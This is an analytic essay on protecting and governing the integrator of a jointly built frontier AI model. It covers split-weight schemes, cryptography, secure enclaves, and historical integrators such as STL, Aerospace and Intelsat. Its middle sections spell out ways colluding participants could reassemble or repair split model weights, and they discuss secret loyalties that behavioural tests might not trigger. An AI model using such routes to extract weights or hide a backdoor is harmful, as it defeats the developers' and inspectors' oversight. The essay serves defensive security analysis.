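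(pRT)^S

With transforms, the attacker needs every stage within three consecutive steps, because pieces one step apart can still be converted to match. The chance for each stage is then about 3pR, and there are T − 2 such windows, so the estimate becomes

(T − 2)(3pR)^S

In a project with many small participants, an attacker might have one machine in a thousand (p = 0.001), with ten pipelines running in parallel (R = 10) and a model of 16 stages (S = 16). Without transforms, the estimate after T steps is (0.01T)^16, which reaches 1 at T = 100, where the approximation no longer works. The exact formula gives a chance of about 90 percent after 500 steps, or just over four hours at 30 seconds per step. With transforms, the chance for each window is 0.03^16, or about 4 in 10^25. A year of 30-second steps contains about a million windows, and the total chance over that year is still less than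 one in a billion billion.

If five equal performers share one pipeline, with one stage each, and are reassigned at random at every step (p = 0.2, R = 1, S = 5), the chance for each window is 0.6^5, or about 0.078. The estimated probability passes 1 by about T = 15, after seven and a half minutes, so the formula is being used outside the range it was derived for. Long and colleagues assume that the attacker has a very small share of the machines, that there are many more machines than places to fill, and that 3pR is below about 0.2, whereas here it is 0.6.

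Counting the possible assignments directly gives a better estimate for the five-performer case. A performer that holds one stage per step can see at most three stages in three steps, so it never gets a matching set of five by itself. Two colluding performers have six assignments between them, which can cover all five stages. With random reassignment, this would happen in 18 percent of three-step windows, and the pair would more likely than not have the complete model within six minutes.

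Even the case with many small participants is less safe than the formula suggests. Suppose an attacker holds stage 2 at noon and again at one o'clock. In a finished model, the two versions differ only by the transforms applied in the hour between, so the attacker can calculate the bridge matrices on both sides of stage 2. It can then join a copy of stage 1 from noon to a copy of stage 3 from one o'clock. The estimate for transformers leaves out this route, which requires only that the attacker see each pair of neighboring stages within three steps. Long and colleagues give a formula for that weaker condition and apply it to networks without skip connections. In the 16-stage example, the exact form of that formula gives the attacker an even chance after about 3,500 steps, or some 30 hours.

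Both cases therefore support keeping each participant at one stage. Long and colleagues recommend that a machine keep the stage it first receives. Five contracted performers could easily do this, since a government knows who they are and can hold each to one stage for the whole project. Rotating staff between organizations would bring back some of the movement that fixed assignments remove.

Protection would then depend on the performers not colluding. If all five copied their stages in the same minute, the pieces would fit regardless of the choice of T. The transforms would still be useful against outside thieves, because copies stolen from five organizations on five different days would not match. But this assumes that everyone deletes the old transforms. Each performer learns the transforms at both of its boundaries, so performers 2 and 4 together learn all four sets. If those two secretly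 kept records, they could align stolen copies from any dates, and it is hard for outsiders to verify that someone has deleted a file.

### Repairing pieces that do not match

An attacker with a mismatched set could also try to repair it with further training. Long and colleagues tested this on the 1-billion-weight Llama model by treating every layer as a separate stage and introducing a mismatch at each boundary. The stitched model's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, began above 60,000, about the same as a model with random weights. Reducing it to 20 took at least 60 percent of the computation needed to train a model to that level from scratch. For a target of 17, the figure was about 80 percent.

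A performer with a fifth of the project's chips would need about three times as long as the original training run to redo 60 percent of the work. Long and colleagues think an individual or a group of attackers could not redo even 10 percent, which is probably true of volunteers on the internet. But a rival government might be glad to save 40 percent of the cost of a frontier model. The repair might also take less computation in a project with five performers, because their model would have only four mismatched boundaries. Long and colleagues published results only for models with many boundaries, though they noticed that models with few responded best to gentler settings, closer to ordinary fine-tuning.

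The attacker may be able to avoid retraining. If the same text passes through the model at two times, the activations at a given boundary differ only by the bridge matrix. An attacker who sees both tables of activations can solve for that matrix with standard algebra if the text is long and varied enough. Long and colleagues reply that identical inputs almost never recur in a large project, and that the other participants would notice a stage sending out false activations to force a match. This reply is less reassuring once the model is in use with a single pipeline, because a performer that could also submit prompts, or that had a friend among the users, could send the same long document twice. The project would have to block repeated prompts or add variation to the calculations.

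Attackers have recently broken other schemes that hide numbers with secret matrices. *When Shuffling Fails* (2026) recovers users' words from a system that disguises a model's working memory with secret orthogonal matrices and shuffling, although the attack relies on that system's restricted structure. *Shuffling is Not Enough* (2026) recovers the exact weights of an image model from a scheme that hides weights by reordering them. Neither attack applies directly to Unextractable Protocol Models. But designers of both kinds of scheme had cited the enormous number of possible arrangements as a defense, and the attackers did not have to search through them.

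A second design divides a mixture-of-experts model among the participants. Such a model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few. In *PC-MoE* (Zhang, Ding and Low, 2025), eight parties fine-tuned one together. Each kept a share of the experts and its own version of the rest of the network, and sent activations to the others when it needed their experts. Accuracy averaged 40.3 percent across seven tests, compared with 40.9 percent when the parties pooled their data and 38.6 percent when each trained alone. Each party needed only about a third of the usual GPU memory.

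The method starts from an existing model, so it does not show that parties could do the original pretraining this way. It also assumes that larger conspiracies are less likely, with each additional member reducing the probability by a constant factor. Zhang and colleagues do not offer evidence for this assumption. It seems reasonable for strangers but less so for five contractors who meet every week, or for performers that the same foreign intelligence service has infiltrated. (Separately trained modules that someone joins afterwards are another way of dividing a model, but they depend on how well engineers can specify the connections beforehand.)

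### Cryptography and protected hardware

Several older techniques also let organizations work with information they cannot read. They hide different things from different parties, and not all would keep a model from its integrator.

| Method | What it hides | From whom | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret sharing | A stored number or file | Anyone with too few shares | Shareholders not pooling their shares |
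| Secure multi-party computation | Data, weights and intermediate results during a calculation | The parties doing the calculation | No collusion, and in the cheaper versions no cheating |
| Secure aggregation | Each participant's own update to a model | The server that adds the updates together | No collusion between the server and enough participants |
| Trusted execution environment | Data, weights and results inside the protected hardware | The machine's operator | Sound chips and physical security |
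| Unextractable Protocol Models | The complete set of weights | Participants, who each see one stage | Mostly honest participants and deletion of old transforms |

Secret sharing divides a number into random-looking pieces. Suppose the secret is 7 and arithmetic starts again from zero at 100, as on a two-digit counter. One person could hold 62 and another 45. Neither can work out the secret alone, but the two numbers add up to 107, which the counter shows as 7. A project could split a backup of the finished weights this way, using little more than extra storage, so that no single performer could read it. But the shares do not run as a model, and if someone combines them on an ordinary server to run it, the operator of that server has the weights.

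Secure multi-party computation avoids this by calculating on the shares. To add two shared numbers, each party just adds its own pieces. Multiplication requires the parties to exchange messages, and the more complicated functions inside a language model need many rounds of messages, which slows the computation. *Federated Inference* (2026) found that the arithmetic alone made small neural networks 50 to 200 times slower, not counting the time to send data over a network.

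Training this way is possible for very small jobs. In *Privacy-Preserving Detection of Rare Disease-Associated Cell Subsets via Secure Multi-Party Computation* (2026), three parties trained a small medical classifier in about 20 minutes on a fast local network. In *VeilTune* (2026), Xie, Zhou and colleagues were the first to fine-tune a language model with the whole training process, including the backward pass, inside multi-party computation. They used RoBERTa-large, a 2019 model with about 355 million weights, and trained only a small add-on called an adapter. For the least demanding of their four tasks, sorting short film reviews, 150 training steps took two and a half hours, and each party sent and received 3.9 terabytes. Over a slower connection like those between distant sites, the same run would take almost 28 hours.

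Those 150 steps covered about 82,000 tokens, while the K2-Horizon flagship's pretraining covered 15.1 trillion. The comparison still makes multi-party computation look more practical than it is, because RoBERTa's main weights are public and Xie and colleagues had to hide only the adapter. They also assumed that both parties followed the protocol and that an outside supplier of random numbers colluded with neither. *SecDVA* (2026) deals with parties that may cheat, and concludes that the extra protection this requires makes complete secure training impractical in realistic applications.

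Running a finished model takes much less computation than training one, but cryptography still makes it prohibitively slow. Das, Azad and Saxena (2026), in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, reviewed 62 systems that use cryptography to hide users' prompts, a model's weights or both. Among the systems with full conventional protection, the largest model has stayed at 13 billion weights since 2024. For a model with 70 billion, Das and colleagues project that each token would take between two minutes and several hours, compared with a fraction of a second normally. Faster methods will no doubt appear, but they would have to be at least a thousand times faster than current ones to be competitive.

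Secure aggregation has much less overhead, but it protects the participants' data rather than the model. In federated learning, each participant trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the resulting updates to a central server, which combines them. Zhang and colleagues note that these updates can reveal the data behind them. In secure aggregation, participants therefore disguise their updates so that the server can read only the total. In a simple version, one participant adds a secret random number and another subtracts it. Encryption can also hide the updates, but with more overhead. *SafeLM* (2026) reports that encrypting updates made each round 18.6 times slower on a single processor core, and estimates a slowdown of about 3 times on graphics chips. Neither method keeps the model secret, because the server sends the combined model back to every participant. In the five-performer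 project, secure aggregation could protect a hospital's records or a company's documents, but every participant would still receive the weights.

Trusted execution environments come closest to being practical at large scale. The processor encrypts everything in a protected area with keys that the machine's operator does not have. It can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of which program it has loaded, which lets a remote party check the program before sending it any secrets. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) explains that such hardware can conceal a program as well as its inputs and outputs. The compute performer could then train a model without being able to read it.

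The slowdown from confidential computing is modest. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) tested one machine with eight B200 chips. Training was 10 to 13 percent slower at the usual 16-bit precision and 24 percent slower in one test at 8-bit precision. Well-configured inference was 1 to 3 percent slower. Confidential.ai, the company behind the study, works in this field, but the method was careful and ran each pair of tests on the same hardware. For NVIDIA's older H100 chips, *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) cites an overhead of 4 to 8 percent and notes that there is little research on models with 405 billion weights or more.

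Frontier training needs thousands of machines, and Asad and Grunseid tested only one. They explain that the protected mode blocks the direct route between a graphics chip and the network, so data has to pass through the main processors and a slower encrypted channel. They expect a new hardware standard to remove this detour eventually, but nobody yet knows how much the detour would slow a large training run. They assumed the hardware was secure and measured only the effect on performance.

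That security has failed several times. In October 2025, The Hacker News (2025) reported an attack called TEE.fail, which came a few weeks after two similar attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap. The earlier two worked on an older type of memory, and TEE.fail was the first to work on DDR5, the current type. For *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built a device for under $1,000 that sits between a memory chip and its slot and records the traffic. Previous work had estimated that such equipment cost about $170,000. The processors always encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way, so the team could recognize patterns and recover the secret keys that sign attestations, even on fully updated Intel machines. They could then forge a statement that a program was running under protection when it was not, and they passed NVIDIA's checks for graphics chips with a borrowed attestation.

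Schneier (2025) points out in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that an attacker needs both physical access to the machine and control of its operating system. A hacker abroad would struggle to get both, but the compute performer has them from the start. Intel and AMD say that their products are not meant to withstand physical attacks and that customers must trust whoever runs the data center. Secure enclaves therefore lose much of their benefit for a project that wants to hide weights from the compute performer.

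Some attacks do not need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts the root secret behind attestation from the first generation of AMD processors with the current type of protection. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on that technology, lists other published attacks going back to 2021. Newer chips fix some of these weaknesses. Chuang and colleagues expect their own attack to remain usable for the foreseeable future, because Intel has told them that a software update cannot change how existing processors encrypt memory. They suggest accepting only machines in places known to be secure. The project would then rely on guards and inspections again, although the hardware would still stop a curious employee without tools.

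A combination looks more promising than any one method. The five performers could each run a stage in protected hardware at their own site and use secret sharing to divide the keys to the stored weights. An attacker would have to defeat the hardware in five guarded buildings. Keys are tiny, so sharing them would add almost no overhead, and encryption within each machine would add perhaps a tenth to the training time. Network delays between sites would probably add more. Allen and colleagues complain that work on decentralized training has mostly tried to show that it is feasible and has rarely compared its costs rigorously with those of central training.

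### What the integrator keeps

Even the methods that hide the weights leave the integrator with its knowledge and authority. Long and colleagues are willing to make the code, data and training settings public, because they aim to sell access to the model and a copycat would still have to pay for the training. Publishing this information would be a serious loss for a government worried about a well-funded rival. The project could keep it secret, but the integrator would still know it.

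Someone also has to write the protocol, the program that assigns the stages, generates the transforms, checks that participants do honest work and decides who may join. A few extra lines could send every transform to a hidden log or make each stage upload a copy of itself. Protected hardware has the same weakness, since it runs whatever program the project approves, including one that exports the weights. The performers would have to read the code themselves and run only versions that all of them had approved. This would give them a check on the integrator, but they would need their own experts who understand the whole protocol, so more people would have architectural knowledge.

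Dividing the weights also does not stop users from imitating the finished model through distillation. Long and colleagues leave such attacks aside, but they cite demonstrations ranging from attacks on simple prediction services in 2016 to the theft of one layer of a commercial language model in 2024. Xie and colleagues show that, in an older protocol that let the data owner see internal activations, 32 examples were enough to copy an adapter so well that the copy agreed with the original on 99.2 percent of test cases. With only the model's output scores, a stronger version of the attack reached about 94 percent. The adapter sorted film reviews, which made it much simpler than a frontier model, and the attackers already had the public model underneath it. Still, the evaluation and post-training performers would see a great many of the finished model's answers as part of their jobs, and the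 integrator would probably see all of them.

### Inspection and control

Hiding the weights from everyone also hides them from people with good reasons to inspect them. Long and colleagues concede that their method can prevent safety evaluations that depend on the weights, such as checking a model's activations for unwanted correlations. They also warn that it could help people host harmful AI services without fear of a takedown or forensic analysis. As a remedy, they suggest that a varied group of participants monitor the model's behavior together and publish regular measurements.

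Behavioral tests would still be possible, but they are a weak defense against a secret loyalty, which might affect a model's behavior only when triggered by something no tester thinks to try. The integrator could still try to install such a loyalty, and outsiders would have lost a possible way of finding it. In this respect, dividing the weights could make the integrator's authority more dangerous.

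The loss may be only partial. Each performer can examine the activations in its own stage, and since it knows the transforms at its boundaries, it can adjust a detector whenever the weights change. Five performers could agree to run such detectors and give the results to an inspector. This would take more effort than examining one file, and the inspector would have to trust reports from the organizations under inspection. Some investigations would also need all the layers at once. The performers would then have to assemble the model for the inspector, even though the project had divided it so that nobody would hold all of it.

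A divided model can be easier to switch off than an ordinary one, despite the warning about takedowns. With a single pipeline, any one of the five performers could stop the model by shutting down its stage. This appeals strongly to people who fear misuse, since nobody could run the system over a partner's objection. But a fire, bankruptcy or quarrel at one performer could also stop the project, and a performer could threaten to withdraw to get its way. Backup copies of each stage would solve this, but if other performers held them, fewer would need to collude to assemble the model and no single performer could switch it off.

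## The view that integration belongs to a body with no stake in the parts

Splitting the weights leaves the integrator with its knowledge and authority. Another approach is to let one organization hold the whole and make sure it has nothing to gain from doing so. The integrator would make none of the parts, compete with none of the performers and earn nothing extra by favoring one of them. The US Air Force tried this in the 1950s with its first intercontinental ballistic missiles. It hired a company to integrate them, barred the company from building them, and six years later moved much of the company's work to a nonprofit.

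### An integrator that could not build the missile

In February 1954 a committee under the mathematician John von Neumann told the Air Force that it would not get a useful long-range missile in reasonable time without a radical reorganization. The aircraft company Convair was then working on the missile, Atlas. The committee wanted a new technical group to direct the entire programme, including Convair.

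Simon Ramo and Dean Wooldridge had recently founded the Ramo-Wooldridge Corporation, after leading guided-missile work at Hughes Aircraft. Ramo recalled in *NASA Oral History* (1999) that they had planned to go into commercial semiconductors and computers, but the Secretary of the Air Force called them in during the company's first week.

The Air Force had to decide whether Ramo-Wooldridge would only advise or be responsible for the whole system. At a meeting in July 1954, Donald Quarles, a senior defense official, said that if the company was a small technical staff, an aircraft company would have to take that responsibility. If Ramo-Wooldridge took it instead, he said, it would have to grow to whatever size the job required. Von Neumann's advisers thought no aircraft company had enough scientific depth.

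In a letter to his superior dated August 24, General Bernard Schriever, who ran the programme, recommended that Ramo-Wooldridge do the systems engineering, which meant designing the missile as a whole and settling how its parts fitted together. Ramo-Wooldridge would also have technical direction of the companies that made those parts, but would remain ineligible to develop or produce the missile or any of its components. The recommendation appears in an appendix to the U.S. Air Force's *Report of the Secretary of the Air Force Management Study Committee* (1960).

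Most of Schriever's reasons concerned speed and talent. The arrangement gave a clear line of authority. The established aircraft companies had too much other work and would struggle to attract leading scientists, while Ramo-Wooldridge's executives had already managed complicated systems. Schriever also argued that a new company with no missile to make or sell could be objective about technical choices. Even so, the Air Force might well have accepted an aircraft company if its advisers had thought one good enough.

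Objectivity matters because improvements to different parts of a missile compete with one another. A 1961 House committee report, reprinted in part in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF's Missile Program* (1964), describes a missile likely to land too far from its target. Engineers can improve the guidance, which adds cost and weight. They can also build a more powerful warhead, or redesign the nose cone so the warhead makes up more of the payload. Each choice brings work to a different contractor, so somebody has to be able to rule against any of them. In the five-performer AI project, an integrator that also sold data would be tempted to conclude that a disappointing model needed more data.

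### How the integrator acquired a stake

The ban did not satisfy the aircraft companies. *The United States Air Force and the Culture of Innovation* (Johnson, 2002) describes their complaint that the Air Force was creating a powerful competitor with inside knowledge of its plans. They wanted the Air Force to go back to hiring one manufacturer to integrate each weapon. Ramo-Wooldridge separated its missile staff, later called Space Technology Laboratories (STL), from the rest of the company and moved its headquarters to another site. The contractors still withheld as much information from it as they could.

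They had some reason to. Every Saturday morning Ramo and Schriever spent three hours reviewing the programme, using charts of how many engineers each major contractor employed. If a contractor's number jumped, they asked whether it had lost a contract elsewhere and was moving idle staff onto the missile. A company that knew this about a rival would have an advantage in the next competition.

The ban also covered too little, because it applied only to missiles and much of what STL had learned was useful for spacecraft. Ramo recalled people in the programme saying that they already had 90 percent of what they needed to put equipment into space. Before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, he had got his board's approval to buy land and start building spacecraft factories. After Sputnik, the company also got permission to build missile hardware for testing nose cones. STL then built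 a lunar probe, lost in August 1958 when its rocket exploded, and the Pioneer 1 spacecraft, which NASA launched that October. It looked to the contractors as if the ban was disappearing.

An AI integrator would find such openings much sooner. STL couldn't sell what it knew until a new industry appeared, but a frontier model is already useful in most industries. If the integrator were barred only from selling chips, data or training software, it could still use the finished model in another business. The ban would have to cover any use of the model for the integrator's own purposes, including speeding up its private research.

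Ramo-Wooldridge needed money for its new ventures and got it from Thompson Products, a maker of car and aircraft parts. The two companies merged at the end of October 1958 to form Thompson-Ramo-Wooldridge, or TRW. STL became a separate subsidiary with its own board, which included no TRW directors or senior managers. But TRW still owned STL and made a good profit from it.

Representative Chet Holifield of California held hearings on the arrangement in February and March 1959. Critics attacked STL's privileged position, and Schriever and TRW's executives defended it. A plan to sell STL to public investors failed because James Douglas, the Secretary of the Air Force, thought the problem would remain as long as private owners profited from STL. Holifield's committee agreed and urged the Air Force to turn STL into a nonprofit like the research organization RAND, or like MITRE, which the Air Force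 and MIT had set up in 1958 to integrate the country's air defense system. Schriever opposed this because he feared that STL's best people would leave. The committee conceded in its report that the Air Force had really bought the scientific talent and business ability of a small group of executives.

### The Millikan report

In September 1959 the Secretary asked a committee under Clark Millikan, an aeronautics professor at the California Institute of Technology, to review the arrangement. Its members included the aviator Charles Lindbergh and men from Bendix and Hughes Aircraft, which both sold equipment to the armed forces. Johnson notes that several other members had taken part in the original choice of Ramo-Wooldridge. Some members therefore had a stake in the outcome, though their interests probably conflicted.

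In early 1960 the committee concluded that the arrangement had "worked extremely well" in technical quality and speed. It cited how quickly Atlas and Thor, a shorter-range missile, had entered service. However, in the foreword to Johnson's book, the Air Force historian Richard Hallion writes that the programme's shortcuts removed some necessary checks and led to a series of failed test flights and cost overruns. The missiles also had top national priority and ample funds, so it is hard to tell how much of the success was due to the integrator.

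The committee nevertheless wanted STL's role to change. The 1954 arrangement had been an emergency measure, and several companies now seemed able to manage such projects themselves, though the Air Force still could not direct them without outside technical help. STL had also grown far beyond what anyone had planned. The Air Force had encouraged or at least tolerated this growth by giving STL tasks outside its main job. Many people feared that STL would become an Air Force "arsenal" that developed and produced advanced weapons. The committee thought STL's growth and unclear purpose were starting to harm its essential work and could restrict competition in technical ideas.

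The committee proposed splitting the role. It expected the Air Force to need help for the foreseeable future with long-range planning, broad initial designs, judging contractors' proposals and monitoring their progress. It recommended giving these tasks to a civilian contractor in a "privileged and continuing position" that did not compete with industry. The committee defined competition to include experimental systems and new technical approaches as well as production hardware, which would have closed the loophole that let STL work on spacecraft. Competing companies should eventually take over the detailed direction of individual projects. They could take over Thor and Atlas soon, but the newer Titan and Minuteman missiles and the satellites would take longer. The permanent adviser would then be responsible for less of each system than STL had been.

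Even so, the committee expected whoever monitored the contractors to get involved in the details of their work. It warned the Air Force to watch for growth and for "possible excessive direction of contractors", and to keep building its own ability to plan and judge weapons.

Johnson describes the outcome as a recommendation for a nonprofit, but the formal recommendations leave the legal form open. Notes attached to the U.S. Air Force report, which not every member endorsed, compare the alternatives. The Air Force could limit a nonprofit's growth only by limiting the work it assigned. With a for-profit company, the negotiated fee might limit growth automatically. The notes also mention that STL, the integrator, owned buildings in which the Air Force's own missile managers were tenants.

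### The Aerospace Corporation

The Air Force announced the nonprofit Aerospace Corporation in June 1960. Max Golden, the Air Force's general counsel, saw it as the last of three steps. The Air Force had first let a single manufacturer integrate each weapon, then hired an integrator that made no hardware, and finally removed the profit motive as well.

The last step was incomplete. Aerospace took over the space programmes, but STL kept the ballistic missiles at Schriever's insistence. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, STL still held the central engineering role on Atlas, Titan and Minuteman in 1964, although Millikan's committee had thought industry could soon take over Atlas. At least three members of that committee had warned that urgent projects needed continuous supervision and that rapid change might drive away the people who provided it. STL's architectural knowledge therefore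 helped it keep its place even after Congress and the Air Force had agreed that its position was a problem. A government that chose a commercial AI integrator for speed and planned to replace it later would probably have the same trouble.

Aerospace also grew. By 1964 it had 1,600 scientists and engineers, a fifth of them with doctorates, and had opened a second office near the Air Force's missile division. The new nonprofit could not undo what TRW had learned under the old arrangement, and TRW became the powerful competitor the aircraft companies had feared.

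### Rules for a privileged adviser

The US government later wrote much of this idea into its general contracting rules for federally funded research and development centers, or FFRDCs. A non-government body runs each center for a government sponsor, as the Aerospace Corporation and MITRE do today. An FFRDC can see government and supplier data that an ordinary contractor cannot, including trade secrets. In return, it must be objective and independent, avoid conflicts of interest and disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor. It may not use its privileged access to compete with private companies. The sponsor must review at least every five years whether it still needs the center and whether someone else could do the work.

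These terms are close to what Millikan's committee wanted, with a regular review of whether the center has outgrown its purpose. They do not always exclude profit, since an industrial company can run an FFRDC as a separate unit. In 2017, a Honeywell subsidiary took over Sandia National Laboratories, which designs parts of nuclear weapons. The essential condition is that the center itself does not compete with the companies whose secrets it has access to.

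Strict rules also reduce the number of willing candidates. Before the Air Force and MIT created MITRE, the Air Force asked 13 companies to propose how they would integrate the air defense system. Only RCA submitted a proposal. Johnson attributes this partly to the condition that the winner could not bid for production contracts. Air Force headquarters then rejected RCA, and MIT did not want the job for itself, so one division of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory was eventually turned into a new nonprofit, MITRE. The companies best able to integrate a frontier AI model are now in the business of selling such models, so they would have even more to give up. A new body would have to hire many of its staff from them.

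### Problems that remain without profit

An integrator with no stake in the parts has less reason to steer contracts to itself, blame a rival's component or take a contractor's ideas. Contractors should also be more open with it than they were with STL. This would help the project, but a nonprofit that contractors trusted would also know more about the whole system than STL could learn from reluctant ones, which would make it a better target for spies.

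Removing profit does little to prevent theft. The University of California ran Los Alamos and had no commercial interest in the bomb, but Fuchs and Hall still passed the design to the Soviet Union. A nonprofit may even be more likely to lose staff who take valuable knowledge with them, since it cannot offer them shares. Millikan's committee discussed bonuses for a nonprofit's executives, which suggests it expected trouble keeping them.

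Nonprofits also have interests. The System Development Corporation, a nonprofit that grew out of RAND, wrote software for the air defense system and wanted to become its integrator. According to Johnson, the company's president realized that hundreds of programmers would need other work once the software was complete. Air Force experts were unimpressed by the company's understanding of the job. A nonprofit integrator in AI could likewise recommend a larger model or another year of tests partly because its staff needed the work.

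The integrator's sponsor could also capture it. A company that misuses a model risks losing its many customers, but an organization whose only customer is a government depends on that government's approval. If officials ordered it to install a secret loyalty, having no commercial interests would give it no extra reason to refuse. This is a serious weakness if the project is meant to prevent a few people from taking control, and an outside board or court would have to provide the check on the sponsor.

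Finally, a sponsor that relies on its adviser may be unable to tell when the advice is bad. Millikan's committee found that the Air Force could not direct advanced missile projects without outside help, although Golden insisted that it "remains firmly in the driver's seat". The Air Force was therefore advised to develop its own experts. A government with an AI integrator would need people who could examine a training plan, repeat some of the tests and argue with the integrator about the results. Adding these people would reduce secrecy, but it would probably be worth it.

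### Who could do this for AI

A government laboratory could report directly to ministers and would have no contract to protect, but it would have difficulty hiring. Notes to the Millikan report favored an organization outside the civil service as necessary for the highest technical competence, and AI companies now offer far larger rewards than missile makers did. An FFRDC could pay more than most government offices and already has rules for handling competitors' secrets. Of the three obvious candidates, it looks the most practical for a project within one country.

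An international body would be harder for any one government to capture. But its member states would have their own stakes in a powerful model, and its computers would have to be in some country, whose government could seize them. Splitting the key to the stored weights among several countries would not by itself stop the host government from copying the weights while the model was running.

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, is an attractive precedent for sharing expensive equipment. It offers little guidance on how rival states could jointly keep a secret, because its founding convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results or make them generally available.

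### What the Genesis Mission assembles

The US Genesis Mission gives the integrator's role to a government department. In *Launching the Genesis Mission*, Trump (2025) ordered the Secretary of Energy to set up and run a platform that combines supercomputers, scientific data, AI models and automated laboratories. The Secretary must also set rules on who may use the platform and who owns the resulting inventions.

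National laboratories do much of the assembly. Oak Ridge leads the American Science Cloud, which connects the department's computers and experimental facilities, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Genesis Mission Spurs New Government-Industry Partnership Model*. Argonne staff help lead work on shared tools for models, data and evaluation, according to ALCF's *Genesis Mission*. All but one of the department's 17 national laboratories are FFRDCs, so the mission combines a government integrator with the kind of adviser that grew out of the missile programme.

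The cloud is distributed. The Department of Energy's *ModCon AIExpo* (2026) lists 12 partner laboratories and describes an environment to which they contribute tools and services, rather than a set of central servers. A separate team supplies the software and hardware that connect the platform, on both open and classified systems, according to the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Infrastructure Team*. That team is probably the closest thing to an integrator with a view of the whole platform, but it does not necessarily have a copy of every model and dataset on it.

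The laboratories also have a stake in the work. They and the department lead 87 of the mission's 278 projects, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research*, so they run a platform that other institutions also want to use. Money can cause similar friction. In an interview with Zhang (2026), *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, the mission's director, Darío Gil, disputed reports that his office was diverting other research funds to the mission.

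Companies supply many of the parts. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported commitments from 11 of them, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI. In *Genesis Mission’s Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions* (Host, 2026), an executive at the consulting company Thoughtworks said companies were making these investments because they expected revenue later. Oak Ridge operates one of its new supercomputers, built with AMD, under a lease. None of this is improper, but a laboratory that depends on a supplier's generosity may find it awkward to recommend a competitor.

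The mission, like the BigScience Workshop, exists to give researchers wider access, so it is weak evidence about whether an integrator can be trusted with a secret model. Companies that contribute credits for their models can also keep the weights and provide only the models' outputs.

### ARIA's plan for a single nonprofit

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) came closer to testing a disinterested integrator. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme set out to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would check whether another system's proposed actions were safe. Human experts and AI would write a mathematical model of a system such as an electricity grid, and the gatekeeper would look for a proof that an action kept the risk of harm below an agreed limit. One group would build the modelling tools and another would try them in real industries. A single organization would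 receive £18 million to do all the machine learning between those two stages.

That organization would adapt copies of an existing frontier model and fit them to the other performers' tools. It was also due to take over maintenance of some of those tools in 2027. It would have brought the main parts of the system together without training a frontier model from scratch.

As early as August 2024, ARIA made the funding conditional on "highly robust governance mechanisms" (ARIA, 2024). Its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), excluded for-profit companies and did not allow universities to be direct hosts, because the agency did not expect them to meet its standards for governance and security. The chosen nonprofit needed a diverse board whose sole mission was to ensure that decisions about its technology served humanity. It also needed excellent cybersecurity and a process for deciding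 whether to release research, model access or weights, even to other performers in the programme. Separate teams would test how well it made those decisions.

Applicants had to explain how they would make nonprofit status as permanent as possible and stop valuable inventions from passing to a spin-off or an exclusive licensee. These safeguards matter because a nonprofit can change its structure, as OpenAI did. It began as a nonprofit in 2015, and a restructuring in October 2025 left its foundation with about 26 percent of a for-profit company, though the foundation kept the power to appoint the board.

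Two of ARIA's terms left room for commercial influence. A company could create an affiliated nonprofit that shared its staff, brand and funding, as long as the two had separate boards and legal structures. TRW had given STL a separate board in 1958, but this satisfied neither the contractors nor Congress. Unlike ARIA's nonprofit, though, STL still earned profits for its parent. Applicants also had to raise at least £3.6 million from outside ARIA, which would have made the organization less dependent on ARIA but might have brought in funders with their own interests.

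ARIA never chose a team. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), programme director David Dalrymple explained that frontier AI had advanced faster than expected and that a dedicated machine-learning team now seemed much less valuable. He thought it more likely than not that ARIA would have selected no team. He did not say whether any applicant had fallen short on governance, so the episode gives little evidence about whether the conditions were workable. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* confirms that the £18 million went to the programme's modelling and proof tools instead. Dalrymple expected ordinary frontier models to gain many of the missing abilities soon, which would leave much of the work to the kind of company that ARIA had ruled out.

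## The view that integrators should be rotated or duplicated

An integrator chosen for its neutrality can still become hard to remove, as the Air Force found when it came to depend on STL. Rotation limits how long any person or organization holds the role. Duplication gives the role to two bodies at once, so each can check the other or take its place. The best precedents are a satellite consortium that replaced its manager and a pair of rival weapons laboratories, though neither arrangement was meant to stop the integrator from learning too much.

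### How Intelsat replaced its manager

In 1962 the US Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), a private company, to build a worldwide satellite system. Pelton (2025) recalls in *Comsat, Intelsat, and the Start of the Global Commercial Space Communications Industry* that the US government first considered separate agreements with individual countries, but that European governments insisted on an international organization. Under interim agreements of August 1964, the members formed Intelsat, a consortium that jointly owned the satellites, and made Comsat its manager.

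Comsat was Intelsat's integrator. It planned the system, negotiated with manufacturers and operated the satellites. But it also had interests of its own. It began with 61 percent of the investment shares, and votes depended on shares. It also sold Intelsat's services in the United States, and one of its vice presidents, John Johnson, chaired the committee that oversaw Comsat.

The partners soon had reason to object. Intelsat's first satellite, Early Bird, worked like a cable between two fixed points, and engineers were planning a much larger one that many countries could use directly. NASA then needed links to its ships in the Atlantic for upcoming crewed flights, and offered to pay for a slightly improved Early Bird if Intelsat could supply it quickly. Reinhold Steiner, the Swiss representative, argued that this satellite would mainly serve the United States and would delay the larger one.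 Comsat had a majority of the votes but needed the support of at least three other members, and Johnson eventually persuaded the committee to build NASA's satellite first. Pelton, who worked under Johnson, is not a neutral witness. The decision may have been sensible, since NASA was paying, but it benefited the manager's own government.

Partners also objected to how Intelsat spent its money. By 1972 the United States supplied 52 percent of Intelsat's capital but received 92 percent of its spending. American companies had a long lead in satellites, so an impartial manager would also have bought mostly American equipment, though perhaps somewhat less. Partners also complained that Comsat did research in its own laboratories that their companies could have done. Under pressure, Comsat raised the share of research that went to outside contractors from 13 percent in 1968 to 50 percent in 1972.

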